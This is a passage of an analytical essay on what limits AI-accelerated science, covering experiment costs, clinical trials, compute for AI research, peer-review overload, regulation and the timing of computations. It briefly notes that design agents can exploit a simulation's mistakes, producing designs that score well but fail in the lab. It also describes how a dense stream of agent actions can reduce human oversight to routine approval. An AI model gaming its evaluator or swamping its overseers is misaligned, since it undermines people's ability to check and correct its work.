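The simplest limit is data that nobody has collected. Antibodies bind their targets with flexible loops, and models predict the shapes of these loops poorly because the training data contain few examples. Large collections of antibody sequences often don't record what each antibody binds to or how strongly. Paying to collect the missing data can fix this, and everyone else can then use them at almost no cost.

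Other questions need a new experiment for every answer, and each run has a price. Computers have predicted millions of new crystals, but a laboratory still has to make and examine each one that matters. In medicine, the number of runs is the number of patients. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between two treatments, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, a trial needs roughly

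n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. If a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%, about 200 patients in each group are enough. If it cuts them from 20% to 18%, the trial needs about 6,000. Tomašev and colleagues point out that each new drug has to beat a growing list of existing ones, which makes improvements harder to demonstrate.

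Some experiments can go only as fast as the process they study. Tomašev and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time." Testing a treatment for a chronic or degenerative disease takes years of follow-up, and testing a drought-resistant crop takes one or more growing seasons in different climates. A funder can pay for fifty fields at once but can't shorten the season. The climate is even harder to study, because there is no second Earth to use as a control.

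The last limit is scarce instruments. Testing a theory in particle physics may require time on the Large Hadron Collider or the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, which take years to build and are expensive to run. Ten thousand AI agents, each with its own theory, would still have to share the same few machines. Patients can also be scarce. If AI gets good at designing treatments for narrow groups, each trial will have fewer eligible people to recruit from. A trial of a drug meant for one patient in twenty needs as many volunteers as a trial of a drug for everyone with the disease, but has to find them in a pool a twentieth of the size.

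### From idea to approved drug

All four limits apply to drug development. Researchers first find a compound that affects a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and test the compound in the laboratory. Phase I trials look for a safe dose in a small number of people. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups. A regulator then reviews the results.

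Tomašev and colleagues cite a cost of $2.6 billion per new drug. That estimate comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), who studied 106 drugs that companies first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. Though old, it is still the usual reference for costs by stage. The table gives costs in 2013 dollars and counts each clinical phase as lasting until the next stage begins.

| Stage | Average time | Average cost | Candidates that go on | Has AI shortened it? |
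|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and finding a compound | Varies, often years | Part of the figure below | Few | Yes, in some projects |
| Improving the compound and testing it on cells and animals | 31 months | $430 million per approved drug for all work before human trials, including failures | Few | Partly |
| Phase I | 20 months | $25 million per candidate | 60% | No clear evidence |
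| Phase II | 30 months | $59 million per candidate | 36% | No clear evidence |
| Phase III | 31 months | $255 million per candidate | 62% | No clear evidence |
| Regulator's review | 16 months | Small by comparison | 90% | No clear evidence |

Only about 12% of the candidates that enter Phase I reach the market, so each approved drug has to pay for seven or eight failures. The estimated cost per approved drug is about $2.6 billion. Companies spend about $1.4 billion of that, including $965 million on trials. The other $1.2 billion, nearly half the total, is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug.

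Companies have good evidence that AI can shorten the first stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a compound ready for formal safety tests. In a 2025 trial, patients on the highest dose gained on average 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while patients on placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger trial needs to confirm the result.

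Another drug, zasocitinib, has got further. World Pharma Today reports that this daily psoriasis pill, developed with AI, succeeded in two late-stage trials in December 2025. More than half the patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and Takeda, which owns the drug, planned to apply for approval in 2026. In a later head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, compared with about 14% for a rival pill, deucravacitinib, according to Dermatology Times' *Breakout Bulletin* (2026). It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to AI, because the companies that discovered zasocitinib also relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

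With a difference that large, about 60 patients in each group would be enough to show which pill works better. Companies recruit many more, partly to look for side effects. By the same rule as for repeated attempts at a problem, a trial needs about 3,000 treated patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, however well the drug is designed.

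The success rate of AI-designed drugs matters more than any single drug. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, where most drugs fail because they don't help patients, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few to rule out a large improvement, but so far AI seems better at making safe molecules with good drug-like properties than at picking biological targets that affect the disease.

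These candidates enter a pipeline that yields few approved drugs. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs that the agency had approved by 9 October, or a little over one a week, whereas agents could propose 46 candidates in minutes.

### Laboratory tests of AI's proposals

A 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested a few such proposals. Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, reads the literature and generates and ranks hypotheses. The paper calls large-scale experimental validation infeasible because the experiments are difficult, slow and expensive. The researchers therefore picked a few medical problems, and expert scientists guided the system and decided which experiments to run first. The results show that the system can produce good ideas with expert help, but not what share of its ideas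 are good.

One of the problems was to find new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Approved drugs are a sensible place to start because their safety is already well understood. Some of the suggested drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at doses that doctors could realistically use. But many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish don't help patients, and Nature Asia notes that the suggested drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

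Co-Scientist also proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, a scarring process that can lead to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that cirrhosis kills more than 1.4 million people a year. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, is using the system to look for medicines. Drugs aimed at some of its targets reduced scarring in organoids, which are small clumps of human liver cells that imitate the organ. Organoids are a better test than a layer of cells, but they have no immune system or blood supply, and they have not been exposed to decades of heavy drinking, as some patients' livers have.

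In another test, the researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria and help them resist antibiotics. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had worked out the answer over about ten years but hadn't yet published it. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's achievement, since an earlier paper from the group contained part of the answer. More importantly, Co-Scientist produced only a hypothesis, while the group had also produced the evidence that it was true.

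*Nature* published a paper on another system, Robin, at the same time. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of Robin's agents search the literature, while a third interprets laboratory results and suggests follow-up experiments. Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin could plan the next round of experiments within minutes, but each round had to wait for people to grow the cells and carry out the work.

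Automated laboratories can remove some of that waiting. A robotic system called Clio mixes battery electrolytes, measures their properties and uses the results to choose the next mixture. It found six fast-charging electrolytes with 42 experiments in two working days. A similar system for proteins, SAMPLE, made sugar-cutting enzymes that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the starting enzymes did, after trying less than 2% of the possible combinations. In both cases the experiments were short, robots could do every step, and instruments could measure the property being improved.

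The results are less clear when a measurement needs interpretation. In 2023 the team running the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempts. The chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and argued that none of the compounds was new. The software had apparently misidentified known, disordered materials as new, ordered ones. The robots made the experiments much faster, but specialists were still needed to identify the products.

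Safety also limits what people will let a robot try. Tomašev and colleagues note that some new battery materials may explode or be highly toxic. An agent running a battery laboratory needs stricter limits than one that mixes harmless liquids.

### Protein structures and hurricanes

AI has advanced much faster in fields where people had already done the measuring. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, it could use about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s and deposited in the Protein Data Bank. Working out a structure has cost very roughly $100,000, so the experiments behind the training data cost something like $17 billion. Expert curators had checked the entries and put them into a standard format. Since 1994 the field had also held a regular contest in which programs predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet released, so everyone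 could see which methods worked.

Weather forecasting had similar advantages. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on decades of global weather records and on nearly 5,000 storms from the past 45 years. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Each new storm tests the model within days. A forecast of the climate in 2100 has neither advantage, because nobody has recorded the conditions it covers and nobody can check the forecast for decades.

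AlphaFold succeeded after most of the necessary experiments had been done and only the thinking was missing, so it isn't evidence that AI can do without experiments. The same methods still struggle with flexible antibody loops, for which no comparable archive of experimental data exists. Someone ranking problems may therefore find it more useful to ask which dataset would make a field ready for AI than how capable the next model will be.

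Such a dataset needn't take fifty years to build. Ding describes a project that made about 776,000 measurements of protein folding stability under the same conditions, and another that collected chemical measurements on about two million RNA sequences. Both teams designed their data for a particular question from the start, whereas the Protein Data Bank accumulated whatever structures interested the people who solved them.

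### AI research and computing power

Experiments in AI research are computations. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes chips, electricity and time. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, as they often do in biology, and agents can do nearly all the other work. This makes AI research a good test of what happens when thinking becomes plentiful but one other input, in this case computing power, doesn't.

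Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked about a scenario in which each employee has 30 digital copies, each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, and the company has enough extra computing power to run them. The amount of thinking would increase 900-fold, while computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

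Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Small experiments would speed up the most, because writing their code takes longer than running them. But some methods that fail in small models work in large ones. For example, training on human ratings may not have improved GPT-2, even though it worked well for GPT-3.

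They disagreed about how much better-chosen experiments would help. One thought people already choose well and noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better judgement could find more of them. If thinking and computing matter equally, the 2-fold guess implies a bottleneck as strong as the one in Jones's main examples, while the 20-fold guess implies almost none. The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, so they don't settle the question.

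OpenAI has since published measurements of a much smaller increase. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

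OpenAI doesn't attribute the rise in experiments to agents alone, because its computing power also grew. Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs, and high-level planning remained very little of their output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This evidence suggests that agents have greatly increased the labour available to run experiments, while people still decide which ones to run.

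Researchers at OpenAI seem to have more experiments ready than computing power to run them. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model, which it suspected of having dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. If the company had been short of ideas, it would have left more of the chips idle.

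Agent use at OpenAI has kept growing. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured this use by its value at public prices. By October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, four times the August figure, and agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor.

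Overall progress has sped up less than the use of agents has grown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change. Limited computing power may be holding progress back, but an hour of an agent's time may also be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and METR had no controlled experiment.

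### How thinking can loosen the limits

Choosing experiments better is the most direct way to get more from a fixed laboratory budget. Ding describes a model that used a laboratory's old records, including those of failed experiments, to learn how to grow materials in hot water under pressure. Its recommended conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experts chose. This halved the failures but produced only 14% more successes from the same number of runs. The gain can be much larger where success is rare, because most of the budget then goes to failed runs.

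Simulation can help in those cases. Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, and a simulation passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Of 1,000 candidates, 9 good ones and 99 bad ones pass, so one in 12 candidates that reach the laboratory is good. The laboratory then needs about an eighth as many experiments for each success. The saving shrinks if agents learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. This problem has occurred in protein design, where programs that predict protein structure also help to generate the designs, and some designs score well but fail in the laboratory.

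Researchers can sometimes answer new questions with old data. Ding cites researchers who used machine learning to look for chemical reactions that nobody had noticed in about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records, which list the weights of the molecules in a sample. They confirmed some of the reactions with new experiments. This kind of work suits cheap agents if the original laboratory kept its records and wrote down the conditions.

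Thinking can also make experiments cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so a once scarce measurement is now routine. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought the best use of abundant thinking might be to design laboratories that give much faster physical feedback. Costs can also rise, as they have in drug development. For decades, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubled every nine years, even as chemistry, computing and screening improved. People call this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law).

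Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that thinking can overcome a shortage of data. Today's models need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and they might need millions of recordings of every job before they could do them all. Forethought expects AI to improve AI research first and to invent a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does, or fewer. Companies could then collect enough data in a few months. Although a trained model often does badly outside its subject, learning methods transfer well, as when the method that mastered chess also mastered Go.

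Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow this process. Companies now improve their training data by copying human experts, but AI that is better than any expert would have to produce its own data. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials and examples that taught models the old ones. But Forethought thinks these problems would slow every stage by about the same proportion. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and a shortage of data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought is less confident about computing power, and says that if large experiments are essential, a shortage of computing power could very plausibly block the acceleration.

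The argument works better for skills than for facts. A person can learn to run a factory machine from a few examples, so an AI might too. But nobody can learn from a few examples whether a particular drug damages the liver after five years. The first time, finding out takes five years. This kind of wait adds the same number of months to every step, however fast the rest becomes. If each of the three advances needed 97 months of trials and review, they would take 109, 103 and 100 months, and no later advance could take less than 97.

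### What this would do for a drug

On the table's averages, a drug takes 128 months from first work on its compound to approval. If AI instantly did all the work that comes before human trials, 97 months would remain, and the drug would arrive only 1.3 times as fast. AI could also speed up recruitment by searching medical records for suitable patients, but they would still have to take the drug and wait.

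Choosing better drug candidates could save more money than time. If AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed in Phase II, trial spending per approved drug would fall by about a quarter, from $965 million to $710 million. If every drug AI chose succeeded, spending would fall to about $340 million. Each drug would still take just as long to test. But patients don't care which drug works, and a company that tests its candidates one after another loses about 50 months each time one fails at the end of Phase II, so better choices would bring the first success sooner.

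More effective drugs would also need smaller trials. Doubling the difference in effect between two treatments cuts the number of patients needed to roughly a quarter. That helps most with rare diseases, where finding patients takes years. Detecting rare side effects would still take many patients.

Researchers can shorten the wait if they find an early sign that reliably predicts the later benefit. Early trials of HIV drugs counted illnesses and deaths. By the late 1990s researchers had shown that the amount of virus in the blood predicted both, so trials could measure the virus after 24 or 48 weeks instead. AI might find similar signs for Alzheimer's disease or ageing, which would speed up trials of later drugs for those conditions. But the HIV researchers could test this link only because earlier trials had measured the virus and followed patients long enough to see who died.

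## Problems that wait for review, approval and responsibility

After a trial succeeds, somebody still has to check the data, decide whether the benefits justify the risks, and answer for the decision if it goes wrong before the drug can go on sale. Most research needs something similar. Referees review papers, ethics boards approve studies, and laboratory directors decide which team uses an instrument first. AI can already do some of this work, and how much more it could do depends on how much of the work is reasoning.

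### The scarcity inversion

The scarcity inversion that DeBardeleben described in October 2026 is a change in relative scarcity. Reasoning would still use energy and hardware, and hard problems would still be hard, but producing one more hypothesis would take far fewer resources than running an experiment to test it.

He expects four things to become scarce. Selection means deciding which questions and proposals deserve more attention. Physical access means being able to run the experiment or make the observation. Validation means working out which claims the evidence supports and how confident to be in them. Institutional choice means deciding whether those claims justify acting, spending more money or accepting a risk, and who is accountable for the decision.

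In his example, a research programme is looking for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose ten thousand compositions, and each later step uses a different scarce resource.

| Step | Candidates left | Main scarce resource |
|---|---|---|
| Agents propose compositions | 10,000 | Very little |
| Simulations screen them | 40 | Computing time and trustworthy simulations |
| The programme chooses some to make | 6 | Expert judgement and laboratory capacity |
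| The instrument schedule has room for some of those | 2 | Instrument time |
| Scientists tie the measurements to calibration records, processing history and the model's assumptions | 2 at most | Careful validation |
| A project leader chooses between the most informative candidate and the one most useful for an urgent mission | 1 | Authority to set priorities |

The simulations remove 9,960 candidates, and the physical steps remove only 38 more. Even if the agents proposed 100,000 compositions, the instrument would still measure only two. Those two might be better materials if the simulations can distinguish excellent candidates from good ones. Doubling the instrument time would let the programme measure four.

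DeBardeleben would require anyone requesting facility time to explain which uncertainty the measurement addresses and how either result would change the campaign. He also warns that candidates that each look plausible may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so he would reserve some capacity for experiments that could expose it. When the schedule has only two places, that means using one of them for such an experiment, and someone has to be willing to defend that decision.

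### How much of review is reasoning

DeBardeleben argues that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something that inference can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution. This is his reply to the objection that capable agents should also make selection and validation easier, since both involve reasoning.

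This reply is stronger on missing measurements than on authority. When the hospital records fit two explanations equally well, no amount of reasoning about those records can show which is right. But people decide who may approve what, and they can change their minds. For example, many mathematicians now accept a theorem as true once Lean has checked the proof and someone has checked the statement, without needing a committee's approval.

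A referee for a paper in theoretical computer science asks whether the proof is right, whether the result is new and whether it is important. Checking the proof is pure reasoning, and looking for earlier work is mostly reading. Judging importance is harder to automate, but it is still thinking. Choosing which papers to accept also requires a committee with authority, because a conference has room for only so many talks.

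STOC, a leading conference in the field, has tried using AI for the first of these jobs. Before submitting their 2026 papers, authors could get feedback from a version of Google's Gemini tuned for mathematical rigour. Woodruff promised them in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the committee wouldn't see the reports. Referees don't have to find the mistakes that authors catch this way.

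Even if AI read papers instantly, though, decisions would still take time. AISTATS's *Call for Papers*, for a 2027 conference on AI and statistics, sets a submission deadline of 6 October and schedules decisions for 20 January, 106 days later. Reviewers have three weeks of that to read. If AI did all their reading in a minute and nothing else changed, authors would still wait 85 days. The conference will give authors an AI review on the same day in November as the human ones. Much of the remaining time also goes on thinking, including authors' replies and the discussion that follows, so AI could probably save more if the organisers redesigned the calendar around it.

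### Who answers for the result

Conferences that allow the use of AI still hold people responsible for the work. STOC lets reviewers use language models, but the reviewers remain responsible for every review and decision, and all listed authors must be human. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, would drop its ban on AI-generated text. Authors must disclose substantive use, and they remain fully responsible for what they submit.

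DeBardeleben wants to keep it this way because accountability depends on consequences for a person's future. A reviewer who passes bad work can lose standing, and an official who approves a dangerous experiment can lose a job. Engineers can shape how an agent behaves, but today's agents have no future of their own that depends on their behavior. The people who let an agent run the equipment therefore remain responsible. Brune and van Erven (2026) go further in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, and say that people must also remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value.

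Responsible human approval is slow because the person has to understand each decision before signing it. If a team of agents makes 5,000 decisions a day and a supervisor spends five minutes on each, reviewing one day's decisions takes more than 400 hours. If the agents refer only 1% of them, the supervisor needs about four hours, but has to trust the agents' choice of which 50 to refer. DeBardeleben cites Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that a fast, dense stream of agent actions can reduce oversight to routine approval. A person who approves everything is still formally accountable, but their approval no longer catches mistakes.

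DeBardeleben suggests letting agents run low-risk experiments alone, while a separate review decides which results the programme accepts as evidence. The boundary between what agents do alone and what needs review can move as people learn where the agents are reliable. The need for authority may be permanent, but a laboratory can reduce the human time it takes by collecting evidence about where its agents fail.

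### Overloaded reviewers

DeBardeleben also suggests a test for organisations, finding the part of the workflow that already produces work faster than the next part can handle. In scientific publishing, that part is writing papers.

According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second doubling took two years, compared with about eight for the first. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

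On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month and three active submissions at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose only about 1%, compared with a trend of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell.

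Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people do. That is a fair description of arXiv's per-person cap, which arXiv calls a stopgap. The cap also treats a careful researcher with a productive laboratory the same as someone posting whatever a model wrote overnight, but moderators don't have time to tell them apart.

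Conferences have the same problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its guess for 2027 was 1,200 to 1,600. In November its public list showed 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read.

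AI can help reviewers read papers, but they will still be overloaded if it speeds up writing more than reviewing. Suppose reviewers can just keep up with authors, and AI then lets authors write ten times as many papers and reviewers read twice as many. Four in five papers would go unread. This is a better answer than the argument from authority to the objection that AI makes checking easier too, because it applies even to work that is entirely reasoning.

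STOC's rules for 2027 are meant to restore the balance by requiring more of authors. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly so that people take responsibility for their work and partly so that reviewers can put a paper into an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a listed author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

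The last rule, which requires a video, is a separate check that authors understand their subject. STOC's committee says AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. A difficult paper used to be decent evidence of understanding, because its authors could hardly have written it otherwise. The rule would have seemed perverse a few years ago, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how well its author speaks. STOC calls all these rules experiments, and the number of papers grew to 1,665 despite them.

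Hiring committees relied on the same evidence. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. The group also wants committees to test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, perhaps by having them explain their work at a blackboard. Recommendation letters have become less useful because many now seem to be written by AI too. Fortnow suggests that AI could interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it.

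Limits like this work elsewhere. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that research funders in Germany and the Netherlands already judge a scientist's record on a few chosen publications, and that the UK's national evaluation of universities follows the same principle. Candidates who know that only three papers count have little reason to produce thirty, so fewer papers get written, which faster reviewing cannot achieve. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges institutions to announce such changes immediately instead of waiting for one another, because researchers are deciding now what to work on.

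### Waiting for permission

A mathematician can post a proof that a conference has rejected, but a company can't sell a drug that a regulator has turned down. On average, the regulator's review takes 16 of the 128 months between early work on a compound and approval. Abolishing the review would make the whole process only about 1.14 times as fast.

The review-time targets of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give some idea of how much of a review is analysis. For a wholly new drug, the agency first takes 60 days to check that the application is complete. It then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug promises a significant improvement in treatment. The legal standard for approval is the same either way, so at least four of the ordinary twelve months seem to depend on how the agency uses its staff, and AI might save that time. The FDA gave its employees a generative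 AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025, but the current targets were set before then and run until September 2027. A reviewer who reads faster may also still have to wait for a factory inspection or for the company to answer questions.

British rules long allowed ethics boards up to 60 days to give an opinion on a drug trial, though reading the protocol takes far less time. In the United States, federally funded research that carries more than minimal risk generally has to go before a meeting of the board. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science. AI could summarise the protocol beforehand and point out a missing safeguard, but it couldn't replace the non-scientist, who is there because scientists shouldn't be the only people deciding what other people may risk.

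Planning decisions take much longer. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that US federal agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. The final documents averaged more than 600 pages. Federal rules at the time required at least 45 days for public comment on the draft and 30 days between the final statement and the decision. These minimum waits add up to 75 days, less than 5% of the average time. The rest went to analysis, drafting, negotiation and queues, so AI could in principle shorten much of it. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit.

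Analysis can't repair a decision that people regard as illegitimate. In 2011 Hawaii's land board voted to permit the Thirty Meter Telescope on Maunakea, a mountain that many Native Hawaiians hold sacred. The board voted before holding the formal hearing that objectors had requested, so the state's supreme court cancelled the permit in 2015. Even a perfect study of the site would not have changed that ruling. The telescope's backers went through a new hearing, and the court upheld a second permit in 2018, but protesters still blocked the road to the summit in 2019.

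### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend this to how AI changes society in general. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

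Their November essay criticises two opposite mistakes. Some people ignore institutions because they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. On medicine, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that trials take years but complain that the conversation usually stops there. They want to know what prevents companies from doing more drug testing by computer and how regulators could work differently, and they have founded a research organisation to study such questions.

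Someone who expects faster change could argue that AI lets people bypass institutions instead of waiting for them to reform. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts without going through a journal, and Lean could check many of the proofs before any referee had read them. A new company built around agents doesn't have to persuade an old one to reorganise. Amodei similarly expects intelligence to find new scientific methods that avoid slow steps.

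This reply is convincing where nobody needs permission and a machine can check the answer, so the institutional view fits mathematics rather poorly. The reply is much weaker for medicines, human experiments and large buildings, because the law blocks most ways to avoid approval. A company can move a drug trial to a country with quicker approvals, but regulators must still approve the drug wherever the company wants to sell it.

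The institutional view is also weakened by its proponents' own evidence. They had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If agents can't yet do such research, their ability is still the main constraint, and reforming the journals won't help much. Institutions limit the pace of research only once agents are good enough at it. Agents reached that point in mathematics in 2026, and in drug design, whether they have reached it seems to depend on the stage.

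### Delays that protect and delays that persist

When AI shortens the thinking a project needs, every other delay becomes more noticeable. If a project takes ten years of thought and then waits two months for a committee to meet, the wait is less than 2% of the total time. If the thinking takes four days, the same wait is 94%. People had no strong reason to question the committee's timetable during the decades when the wait was such a small part of a project.

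Some waits produce information or give people a fair hearing. Following patients for a year shows whether a side effect appears after six months, and a public comment period lets neighbours object before construction starts. Other waits exist because a committee has always met every second month, or because three boards each insist on reading the same form. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a consultant's essay on business, Neely (2026) calls this second kind "habit wearing a compliance badge". Neely admits that organisations can break controls they later wish they had kept if they redesign their approvals quickly.

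A reformer can ask what mistakes a delay prevents, how often, and whether anyone outside the institution would lose a right without it. US ethics rules have already changed along these lines. Since 2019, most minimal-risk studies have no longer needed a yearly review, and since 2020, most federally funded studies at several American sites have needed approval from one board instead of one at each site. These changes did not require AI or remove participants' protection against dangerous experiments.

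Many practices that cause delay also provide some protection. Anonymous submission made it harder for STOC to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it also gave unknown authors some protection against reviewers who favour famous names. The committee gained speed by ending it, but gave up some of that protection. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how reviewers treat unknown authors in 2027. The committee could measure this by comparing those authors' acceptance rates with those of earlier years.

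The first Covid-19 vaccines show how much time an institution can save without skipping the waits that matter. The FDA authorised one in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But the FDA refused to consider a vaccine until at least half the participants in its main trial were two months past their last dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks.

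## Whether to start now or wait for cheaper thinking

Apart from the delays that institutions impose, researchers can choose to wait until AI thinking is cheaper. If its price keeps falling 13-fold a year, an analysis that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 a year from now, but waiting means going without the answer until then. Astronomers faced much the same choice in the 1990s, when they could get a faster computer by waiting to buy one.

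### When a late start finishes first

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues showed that some calculations finish sooner if the owner delays buying the computer. At the time, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months, a trend called Moore's law. If a calculation would take 41 months on a machine bought today, an astronomer who spends a year on other things and then buys a machine can finish it in another 26 months, about three months ahead of a colleague who started at once.

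The general rule needs only a little algebra. Let N be the number of years the job would take with the capacity the budget buys today, and let g be the rate at which capacity per dollar grows. After a wait of s years the run takes N × e^(−gs) years, so the job finishes

s + N × e^(−gs)

years from now. One more day of waiting adds a day to the first term and shortens the run. It shortens the run by more than a day whenever the run would last longer than 1/g years. So the owner should wait until the run is down to 1/g years, which happens after

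ln(gN) / g

years. Under Moore's law 1/g is 26 months, and any shorter calculation should start at once. Gottbrath and colleagues found this reassuring, since otherwise it would always pay to wait and nobody would get anything done.

For AI thinking, if capacity per dollar grows 13-fold a year, g is about 2.56 and 1/g is 0.39 years, or 4.7 months. A team whose job would take ten years now would finish soonest by waiting about 1.27 years. The same budget could then finish the job in 0.39 years, for a total of about 1.65 years. Shorter jobs gain much less from waiting. For a job that would take six months now, the best wait is five weeks, and the team finishes only five days sooner.

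The astronomer in this model buys one machine and keeps it. A team that signs a long contract for a fixed amount of AI capacity is in the same position, but a team that pays by the token can switch to cheaper models as they appear. The table compares four ways of spending the same yearly budget on the ten-year job.

| How the team spends its budget | Time until the answer |
|---|---|
| Starts now and keeps the same capacity | 10 years |
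| Waits 1.27 years, then starts and keeps the same capacity | 1.65 years |
| Starts now and always uses the cheapest suitable model | 1.28 years |
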